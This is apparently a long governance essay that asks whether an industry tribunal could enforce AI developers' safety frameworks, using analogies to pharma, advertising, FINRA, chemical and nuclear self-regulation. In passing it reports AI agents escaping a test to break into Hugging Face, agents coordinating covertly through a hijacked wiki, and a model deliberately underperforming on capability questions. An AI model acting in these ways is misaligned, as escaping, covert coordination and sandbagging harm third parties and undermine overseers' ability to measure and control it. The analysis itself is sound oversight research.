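The PMCPA found no breach on 65% of the matters it considered from the 2024 complaints. An unbiased AI tribunal that cleared the accused at the same rate would have a 27% chance (0.65³) of doing so three times in a row. For a biased tribunal that cleared the accused 90% of the time, the chance would be 73%. Three clearances in a row are therefore 2.7 times as likely if the tribunal is biased. After seeing them, someone who thought there was a 20% chance of bias should raise that to about 40%, which is grounds for suspicion but not much more.

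Another problem is that nobody knows how often an unbiased tribunal would rule for AI developers. At the NAD, advertisers won outright in only 6 of the 92 cases where it ruled on the claims, so three complete victories in a row would be very surprising there. If most complaints against AI developers were weak, an unbiased tribunal might clear the developer 80% of the time. The chance of an unbroken run of acquittals would then fall below 5% only after 14 cases, which would take seven years at two cases a year.

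Outsiders can examine a tribunal more closely when they have more data, as FINRA's arbitration results show. FINRA publishes how often investors win before panels made up entirely of "public" arbitrators, who lack close ties to the securities industry, and before panels where one of the three arbitrators doesn't meet that standard. From 2021 to September 2026, investors won 37% of 685 cases before the all-public panels and 26% of 231 cases before the others. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap gives critics something specific to ask about, but it doesn't prove bias, because the parties have some say in who sits on the panels and the two groups of cases may differ.

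In 2025 alone, the figures were 35% and 29%, and the second was based on 31 cases, so chance could easily explain the difference. Even FINRA needs several years of results to make this comparison meaningful, and an AI tribunal would need more than a century to hear as many cases as the smaller group contains.

The investors' lawyers at PIABA (2026) argue more simply that the system "overwhelmingly favors brokerage firms", since investors won less than 30% of final hearings in 2025. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between panels, because brokers may settle the cases they expect to lose. But a debate like this is only possible because FINRA has hundreds of results to publish.

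### Cases that nobody can bring

AI disputes may be rare because almost nobody is in a position to start one. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model's release. The current number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how many a tribunal would receive.

Outsiders would also struggle to find breaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that external checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audits exist. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave twelve companies' frameworks a median score of about 18% and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them.

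Of the 100 complaints that went forward at the PMCPA in 2025, 61 came from people who said they were health professionals. Health professionals can see the evidence themselves because they receive the emails and attend the awards evenings. Nine complaints came from other drug companies and only two from current or former staff and contractors. In AI, the evidence often consists of internal test results that hardly anyone but staff can see, so a tribunal would have to rely heavily on current or former staff and contractors for its cases.

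Two cases a year is probably too low an estimate, as the reply argues. If a tribunal with clear rules and protection for whistleblowers attracted 40 complaints a year, and the same proportion went forward as at the PMCPA, it would hear about 15 cases a year. Under a shared code that lasted five years, it would build up about 75 precedents. That is enough to train a panel and give companies a fair idea of what the rules mean, though bias would still be slow to detect.

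### Making cases out of inspections and near misses

A tribunal could also open cases itself. The National Advertising Division (NAD) opens about a fifth of its cases after monitoring advertisements. It still acts as a tribunal in those cases, because the advertiser can answer the charge and the NAD publishes a reasoned decision.

AI produces plenty of incidents that a tribunal could consider. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. If each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members published as many, there would be 114, not far short of the NAD's annual caseload. But OpenAI may have had more incidents than the others, or been more willing to disclose them.

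For an agent's misbehaviour to count as a breach by its developer, the code would need rules about containing agents and reporting incidents. Those rules could produce the minor cases that a tribunal needs. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and says OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the incident became public. If the code required disclosure within 30 days, a panel would only have to compare the date the developer learned of an incident with the date it disclosed it.

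But a company that expects to be punished for each incident it reports will report fewer of them. To encourage reporting, US aviation lets pilots usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The PMCPA offers no such protection. A company's admission starts a case against it, and only four of the 100 cases in 2025 began that way. An AI tribunal could punish late reporting but not the reported incident itself. Companies would then keep reporting, but the tribunal would lose most of the 114 cases.

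Routine inspection avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anyone confessing. INPO already works by inspecting its members' nuclear plants. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes inspection as the main form of enforcement. The body's staff would audit a developer's work, from selecting training data to monitoring after release. If the developer disputed a finding, the two sides would try to settle it, and only the rare disputes they couldn't settle would go to a formal hearing.

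Inspections would spread the fixed costs over more work and give inspectors plenty of practice. They would also provide the missing minor penalties, since Thomas would let the body order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. Judges would share the practice if they also did the inspecting, but a developer could fairly object to being judged by the people who had accused it. If an AI body kept the two roles apart, as the PMCPA does, its judges could have as little work as they would without inspections.

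Such a body would mainly be an inspectorate, with a small tribunal attached for appeals. That may well be a better design for AI, but choosing it means accepting that complaints alone would not sustain a tribunal. It also makes publishing the body's findings more important. FINRA warns that its count of formal actions leaves out the many investigations it closes informally or without action. If an AI body settled nearly everything in private, outsiders would again see perhaps two rulings a year, and those would come from the most bitter disputes. If it published a short, reasoned account of every finding, including the settled ones, companies could learn from them and critics could count them.

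## Whether rival AI companies share a reputation

When an industry body publishes a finding against one AI developer, the other developers may lose business too, or they may gain the customers it loses. They are more likely to support a tribunal if they expect to lose business, because companies often fund one to protect themselves from one another's mistakes.

Researchers call an industry's shared reputation a reputation commons, by analogy with a common pasture that one careless farmer can ruin for the rest. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that outsiders rarely see how a firm operates, so they treat an accident at one firm as a clue to how similar firms operate. Governments sometimes penalise a whole industry for the same reason. When the US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer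 a fee towards the clean-up.

*Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, treats an industry's reputation as a "weak link" good, which means it depends on the worst performer. A careful firm in such an industry has good reason to want its rivals policed.

But a shared reputation also gives firms a reason to hide one another's breaches. Suppose an industry has four serious breaches a year, and outsiders hear about one of them. A tribunal then halves the number of breaches and publishes its findings on the remaining two, so the number of public scandals doubles. If each scandal costs every uninvolved firm $50 million, those firms each lose an extra $50 million a year, on top of paying for the tribunal. They would prefer a body that prevented breaches and kept quiet about the rest. A ruling may do less damage than a leak because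 it can come with a remedy, but in this example it would have to do less than half as much for the uninvolved firms to benefit.

### When a rival's disgrace is good for business

If outsiders can tell the firms apart, a scandal may put some customers off AI products altogether and send others to a competitor. Suppose three AI companies each sell $30 billion a year and one is disgraced. Total demand falls by 2%, which costs each company $600 million in sales. A tenth of the disgraced company's remaining business then moves to its two rivals. Each rival gains $1.47 billion from the switch, leaving its annual sales $870 million higher than before the scandal.

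With 100 companies of the same size, each rival would still lose $600 million, but its share of the switching customers would be worth only about $30 million. In general, if there are *n* equal firms and a fraction *w* of the disgraced firm's business switches, a rival breaks even when total demand falls by

w / (n − 1 + w)

| Equal-sized firms | Fall in demand at which rivals break even, if 10% switch |
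|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.003% |

A scandal at one company can benefit its rivals in a small industry, unless it drives many customers away from the product altogether. In a large industry, almost any fall in demand outweighs what a rival gains. Because there are few AI developers, a shared reputation is a less reliable motive for them to police one another.

A car recall can also hurt the company's rivals. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company issuing the recall. This happened even though the US car industry had only a few large producers and buyers could tell a Ford from a Chevrolet. Presumably investors thought the recalls revealed a problem that General Motors had too.

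### How Responsible Care protected the chemical industry

US chemical companies shared a bad reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the proportion of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. This was the background to Responsible Care, the programme that followed the Bhopal disaster.

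Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others. They searched newspapers for fires, leaks and explosions between 1980 and 2000 and studied 92 accidents, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they estimated how the shares of other companies with chemical operations would normally have moved with the stock market, then added up the differences between the actual and expected movements over five days. The study covered 735 firms over the whole period.

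Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and after that it was negligible. Over the whole period, an average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4%, so in the late 1980s a competitor's accident could hurt a company almost as much as one of its own.

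The rise after Bhopal is less certain than the fall after Responsible Care, because only about 4% of the observations, equivalent to about four accidents, date from before Bhopal. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the later fall, and found that the time since the disaster explained little.

Responsible Care seems to have reduced the damage that members' accidents did to other companies. Members got no more protection than non-members, so a company could stay out and still benefit.

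King and Lenox examined whether the programme's members also behaved better. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production, and combined the results for each firm.

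This study is the source of Lenox's finding that members cleaned up no faster than non-members. The evidence that members were slower lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, although that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were reducing theirs too.

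Together, the two studies suggest that an industry body can repair a shared reputation without making its members behave any better than outsiders. Barnett and King suspect that much of the repair came from communication. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, told local officials about the risks and coordinated their response after accidents, while the trade association spent millions on advertising. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King worries that such programmes may gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public. But members could have become better at preventing explosions without reducing their routine toxic emissions any faster than outsiders.

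Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, also by King, describes how the industry added outside checks and a system for disciplining members to the programme after the research appeared. King reports that participants then became more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. Fear for a shared reputation was enough to start the programme, but it took another decade and unfavourable research to bring real enforcement.

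### Why customers might judge two companies together

German credit cooperatives, small banks owned by their members, had a similar problem in the nineteenth century. A mainly urban group of cooperatives complained that bad news about a mainly rural group damaged its reputation, and it campaigned for compulsory audits. An 1889 law required an audit every two years, but each group kept complaining that the other's standards were too low.

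The complaint is odd, because a depositor could see which group a bank belonged to. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, built a model of when it makes sense. Two groups of producers sell a good whose quality buyers discover only after paying. An auditor sets each group's quality but cannot commit in advance to keeping it high. If the two groups have separate auditors and unrelated costs of producing quality, buyers learn nothing about one group from a bad purchase from the other, and the groups do not share a reputation. If their costs are the same, buyers do learn about the other group, and each group's quality affects the other's sales.

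A single auditor can create a common reputation for two different groups, but only if the groups are not too different and the cost of serving an extra customer falls as sales grow. To illustrate the second condition, suppose buyers will pay 10 for a good they expect to be of high quality, and a producer in group B has to spend 4 on each customer up to a certain number and nothing on any beyond that. Income next year is worth 90% as much as the same income this year.

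If group A's quality is high this year, its satisfied customers will also buy from B next year. B will then have enough customers that serving one more costs nothing, so each extra customer it wins through high quality is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. If A's quality is low, its customers won't buy from B, and B will have to spend 4 to serve each extra customer, which reduces that customer's worth to 0.9 × (10 − 4), or 5.4. If high quality costs B 7 per extra customer, B gains from providing it only when A does too. Quality in the two groups therefore rises and falls together, and buyers are right to judge one group by the other.

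AI developers meet some of these conditions. They build similar models in similar ways, so an agent that escapes from a test at one company is a reason to worry about agents at the others. The cost of serving customers may also fall as companies learn from experience, and Evans and Guinnane say their second condition could hold in such a case. It is less clear whether the developers' safety costs, or the amounts they are willing to spend on safety, are similar enough.

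A shared reputation can strengthen the incentive to be careful. Neeman, Ory and Yu (2016) show in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* that firms selling under one brand are tempted to rely on one another's efforts, but can still have stronger reasons to invest in quality than separate firms would. This happens, for example, when quality control is the main concern and the brand starts with a poor reputation, as might be true of AI agents after a bad year.

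The main weakness of Evans and Guinnane's model, when applied to AI, is that it assumes every producer is a local monopolist, so none can win a competitor's customers by looking safer. That assumption fits electricity companies much better than it fits Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for customers.

### The nuclear operators who inspect one another

Electricity companies also provide the strongest evidence that a small industry with rare disasters can police itself. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

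INPO inspected 104 reactors, operated by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Scientific American's *Safety First* explains that employees of other plants take part in the inspections and can spot faults that the plant's own staff have stopped noticing. INPO reports its findings privately to the plant's chief executive and gives the plant a confidential rating. The rating influences what the industry's mutual insurer charges, so a bad one can cost a utility money even if the public never hears of it.

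The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how this works when a company resists. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to the board of its owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president, Austin (1988), then passed the letter to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

INPO's inspectors had found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and put the plant in category 5, the lowest. When the managers reacted defensively, Pate sent the chief executive a special letter and later met the company's two top executives in private. INPO inspected again in October 1986 and raised the rating to 4.

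Five months after that inspection, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant because of reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. Internal investigators heard allegations that nearly all the control-room operators had slept or been inattentive at some time in the preceding months. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. In its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the NRC also blamed plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

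The rest of the industry then put pressure on the company. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a five-member industry panel to advise on the recovery, which twice told senior managers that they were failing to accept responsibility. Two executives from other utilities joined INPO on a visit to the company's headquarters. When the chief operating officer resisted showing INPO the internal investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and got access. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, less than a week after forwarding Pate's letter, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

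INPO noticed the trouble 27 months before the shutdown, but its private warnings did not fix the problem, and its last inspection before the shutdown gave the plant a better rating. Pressure from other companies was strongest after the NRC had closed the plant. King and Lenox call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and judged it highly successful. They add that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

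The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations avoids the conflict between policing its members and protecting the industry's reputation by keeping its findings confidential. Its engineers can be blunt with a chief executive because the public won't hear the criticism. The secrecy is acceptable partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission carries out its own inspections and can close a plant. If an AI body kept its findings confidential without a similar regulator behind it, the public would have to trust the body's own account.

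INPO is also an inspectorate, not a tribunal. It does not hear complaints from competitors or the public, or decide between conflicting accounts of an event. Its success is therefore good evidence for the inspections Thomas proposes for AI, but not for a tribunal attached to them.

Nuclear utilities also don't compete with each other the way AI developers do. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between the utilities. A nuclear engineer who visits another company's plant is unlikely to learn anything that would help take its customers, but a Google engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model might.

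After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US commission considered INPO as a model for oil companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* pointed out that the oil industry had many more companies and more varied technology, and that its executives worried about revealing proprietary techniques. Scientific American reported that the oil industry might also need an exemption from antitrust law. AI has fewer companies, which helps, but it would face the same problems with proprietary techniques and antitrust law. According to Claims Journal, the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any new body for oil should supplement strong federal regulation.

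Nuclear operators also need the government's permission to run their plants. After another serious accident, the NRC could restrict all of them at once, however well each had behaved. AI developers in the United States don't need a licence to release a model. They still have reason to fear new laws, but that threat is less immediate.

### What the Hugging Face break-in did to rivals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the incident also affected four other public services. The evaluator METR later investigated the agents' behaviour. The break-in could also damage rival developers' reputations if the public blamed AI in general rather than OpenAI.

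Lenox classifies industries by whether outsiders can assess a firm's behaviour and whether they can tell the firm from its competitors. Outsiders could do neither with most chemical companies, so their anger fell on the whole industry. Many people can tell ChatGPT from Claude, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies can check which of the two has safer agents. An AI company can therefore gain by claiming to be safer than its rivals, whether or not it is.

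Press coverage fits this description fairly well. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) and other early reports named the company in their headlines. *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* (Hawkins, 2026) presented the incident as an attack on a competitor, which makes it hard to blame the AI industry as a whole. California sued OpenAI in November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

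Within about two weeks of the disclosure, security specialists were debating how to control AI agents in general, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). A bank that bought agents from Anthropic would have had good reason to follow that debate, since it could not be sure they would behave any better than OpenAI's. If the bank then delayed a purchase, Anthropic would have lost money because of OpenAI. But Anthropic would have gained from the break-in if another bank had replaced its OpenAI contract with an Anthropic one.

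It is unclear which of these happened more often. Polls on trust in each company, taken both before and after July, could help. If trust fell only in OpenAI, that would suggest its reputation is largely separate from those of Google and Anthropic, while a similar fall for all three would suggest a shared one. Polls about AI in general can't settle this, because either pattern could lower the average by the same amount. Sales figures would be better, especially if they separated customers who changed supplier from those who stopped using agents.

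Share prices are much less useful here than they were for chemicals. Anthropic had no listed shares until November, so it had no share price to track in July. Amazon and Microsoft, two other members of the Frontier Model Forum, have invested in OpenAI, so a fall in their shares could reflect a direct loss on that investment. All the listed members also have large businesses outside AI.

Even without those complications, one incident would not be enough to detect a loss of 1.1%, the size Barnett and King found. In their data, the five-day result for a single company typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If four companies' results varied independently by that much, their average would still vary by about 5 points. Shares in big technology companies may be steadier than those of small chemical firms, but even if they varied by only a third as much, chance alone could easily move the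 average by more than 1.1%.

*OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would use new training environments to teach its models to distrust instructions that arrive from other agents outside approved channels. That remedy is for OpenAI's own models, but any company that runs large numbers of agents could find them influencing one another in ways it did not intend. A competitor that boasted about its own agents would be taking a risk, because the boast would make a similar incident of its own look much worse.

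This risk may be the best argument that AI developers partly share a reputation. Two months after the break-in, news outlets reported that Google and Anthropic were planning a standards body with OpenAI. That would have been a strange choice if they had expected to profit by distancing themselves from OpenAI. It could be explained by Barnett and King's account of the chemical industry, in which a crisis makes companies see that they depend on one another. But the timing is only weak evidence, because the companies could also have wanted to head off legislation or to have a say in the rules that applied to their largest competitor.

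Cross-shareholdings don't always tie the companies' fortunes together. If a scandal cut the value of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI by 10%, Amazon would lose $5 billion. But it would recover all of that if the same scandal raised Anthropic's shares by just over 3%, because its stake in Anthropic is much larger.

A tribunal could still work if the developers' reputations are mostly separate, because rivals would then have a strong motive to bring complaints. AT&T takes T-Mobile to the advertising tribunal to stop claims that could win over AT&T's customers, not to protect the reputation of mobile phone companies in general. AI developers that compete on safety would have the same reason to challenge one another's safety claims, and each might accept the occasional ruling against itself in order to be able to stop a rival's false advertising. So a shared reputation is probably not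 essential to a tribunal, although it gives companies a reason to help pay for one.

Such complaints would cover only the promises companies use to attract customers. A developer could avoid them by advertising less and keeping its safety framework vague. Rivals would also have an incentive to exaggerate, so the panel would have to check their claims. If Google complained that OpenAI had falsely described its agents as safely contained, the panel would need to find out how well the containment worked.

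## Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

A developer accused of breaking a promise tied to a capability threshold can answer that its model never crossed the threshold, and a panel would have to rule on that first. It would have to decide what the threshold's wording means, which version of the model counts, how hard the testers tried, what result would rule out the danger, and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

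### One threshold, two readings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human guidance. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

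Some safety specialists thought the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had crossed this threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked alone over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. But he also saw how OpenAI could disagree, because "all severity levels" might mean that a model must also exploit the worst flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. It was unclear whether these models had done so.

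The phrase can reasonably be read as describing a broad ability or as a checklist. A few serious successes are good evidence that a model has the broad ability, but under the checklist reading, a model that lacks even one item has not crossed the threshold.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan which reading it used, but its later conduct fits the checklist reading better. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named a different model, Astra, as the first to reach Critical. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. This does not explain why the July models did not qualify under the alternative test, which concerns new kinds of attack.

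### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the company's safety framework.

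The disputed passage is one row of a table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of High cybersecurity models, with no further condition. In the risk column, it mentions models that have High cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI held that the condition in the risk column also limits when the safeguards apply. Since it believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, it concluded that the safeguards were not required. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous.

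*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written when the framework was new, had already questioned in a footnote whether the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to suit the occasion.

Even so, the text favours the Midas Project's reading. In an appendix, OpenAI lists several ways to satisfy the requirement, and one is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. That option would have little point if the requirement never applied to such models.

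The documents also show that the complaint needed some correction, because OpenAI tied these safeguards to large-scale use inside the company, so releasing the model to the public was not itself the breach. A panel would have had to find out how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, which the company's records should show. The system card describes monitoring of all internal Codex use, but this reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. OpenAI could still have pointed to other evidence, such as tests in which the model rarely behaved deceptively.

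If OpenAI was using the model on a large scale and had no other adequate safeguards, the ruling would have depended on two things:

| | Panel finds no long-range autonomy | Panel can't tell | Panel finds long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's reading | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's reading | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The dispute over wording was mostly about who bears the burden of proof. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy, while OpenAI's reading requires the complainant to show that the model has it. The two readings give different results only if the panel can't tell whether the model has autonomy.

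"Can't tell" was also the most likely finding. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on rough substitutes. The other evidence conflicted. The US government's AI testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, while the security lab Irregular found that it could solve none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks autonomously.

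OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but classed it as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards out. OpenAI could argue that its internal experts had considered the matter and agreed that the model lacked autonomy. But a panel would have been entitled to ask why OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution only with cybersecurity.

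### Why a low score may not clear a model

Suppose instead that a developer reports a score just below the threshold. The panel would first have to check that the developer tested the right model. OpenAI's framework calls for a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, run on the highest settings with the best available software for using tools, because a determined attacker might achieve the same setup. The version on sale can look much safer. Irregular tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, which is normal practice, but a complainant could ask what changed afterwards. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a particular model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision.

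The number of attempts a model gets can affect its test result as much as its ability does. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model tries to break into simulated networks. It gets 16 attempts at each of 15 scenarios and passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass a given scenario about 81% of the time, compared with 10% if it had only one attempt.

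Failures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and failed all 16 attempts at each of the other three. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate on each failed scenario could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the instructions and tools the testers used. Earlier models had solved one of the scenarios only when testers gave them certain memory addresses, so a single hint could turn a failure into a success.

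A model may also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

OpenAI accepts in its framework that one round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. The outside commentary objects that a safety test should find an upper bound, and suggests adding a safety buffer for what better testing might achieve. If the threshold were 60% and the buffer 10 points, a model that scored 52% would count as having crossed the threshold. The buffer's size would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developers could agree on it before any of them had a model to defend. A panel could then add the buffer to the score instead of guessing how much better the testers might have done.

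Choosing a test that stays useful is getting harder, though. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR needed new, harder tasks to measure this, and comparing models with people on such tasks requires a skilled person to spend up to 27 hours on each one.

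Developers can misjudge their own models too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An outside panel with less access is unlikely to find it easier to judge a model before something goes wrong.

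### How much doubt is enough

If an AI panel thought there was a 30% chance that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer would win under the PMCPA's standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. It would lose if it had to show that the chance was below 5%.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes more sense for thresholds meant to prevent mass deaths, and the developer has most of the evidence anyway. But a competitor could then easily make an accusation that was very expensive to disprove. A fair compromise would be to require the complainant to produce some credible evidence, such as a test result or an employee's testimony, and then require the developer to answer it.

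A panel would also have to decide how far to defer to the developer. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment" as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company's leadership appoints the group and makes the final decision about release, subject to the board. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had promised only to follow this process. A panel that agreed could decide the case from meeting minutes, but it would have to clear a company that followed the process and reached a foolish conclusion. If the panel instead decided for itself whether the model was dangerous, it would need to redo much of the testing.

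A middle course is to ask whether a competent developer could reasonably have reached the same conclusion from the evidence it had at the time. This would protect developers from being judged in hindsight. In July, Johnston argued that the Hugging Face attack showed OpenAI's models clearly had long-range autonomy. The attack was strong evidence about the models involved, but GPT-5.3-Codex was not one of them, so a panel judging its February release should have given the attack little weight.

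Developers have a financial reason to prefer the narrower reading of a rule. OpenAI now requires much closer monitoring of its most capable models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves.

### A code the accused can rewrite

A panel could handle most changes to a developer's framework by applying the version in force when the disputed act occurred. The GPT-5.3-Codex case was harder because OpenAI published its explanation of the rule on the day it released the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule earlier. Similarly, courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. A panel that did the same would encourage developers to write clearly, but also to promise less.

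Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the company's promise to pause development, partly because danger is hard to measure. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic also cited slow government action and a political shift towards competitiveness as reasons for the change.

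These reasons weaken the case for having a tribunal enforce thresholds. A hearing is unlikely to settle the matter if the company that built the model could not settle it with a long laboratory study. But these reasons also suit Anthropic, which had a competitive incentive to drop the promise. A panel might have concluded that a developer unable to show its model was safe should keep the safeguards on.

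GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. It also warned that other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A tribunal could increase this risk, since it would punish a company for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it.

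Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, 19 weeks after version 3.0. Some of the changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Others changed the capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A ruling on whether a model had crossed the old biological threshold would be of limited use in interpreting the new one.

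OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework too. The existing version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. So a panel might have to investigate a competitor's model to find out what OpenAI's rules required.

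### Rulings that arrive after the next model

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex by 5 February 2026, about one every seven weeks. In November OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below the High level for cybersecurity, and less than three months later it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

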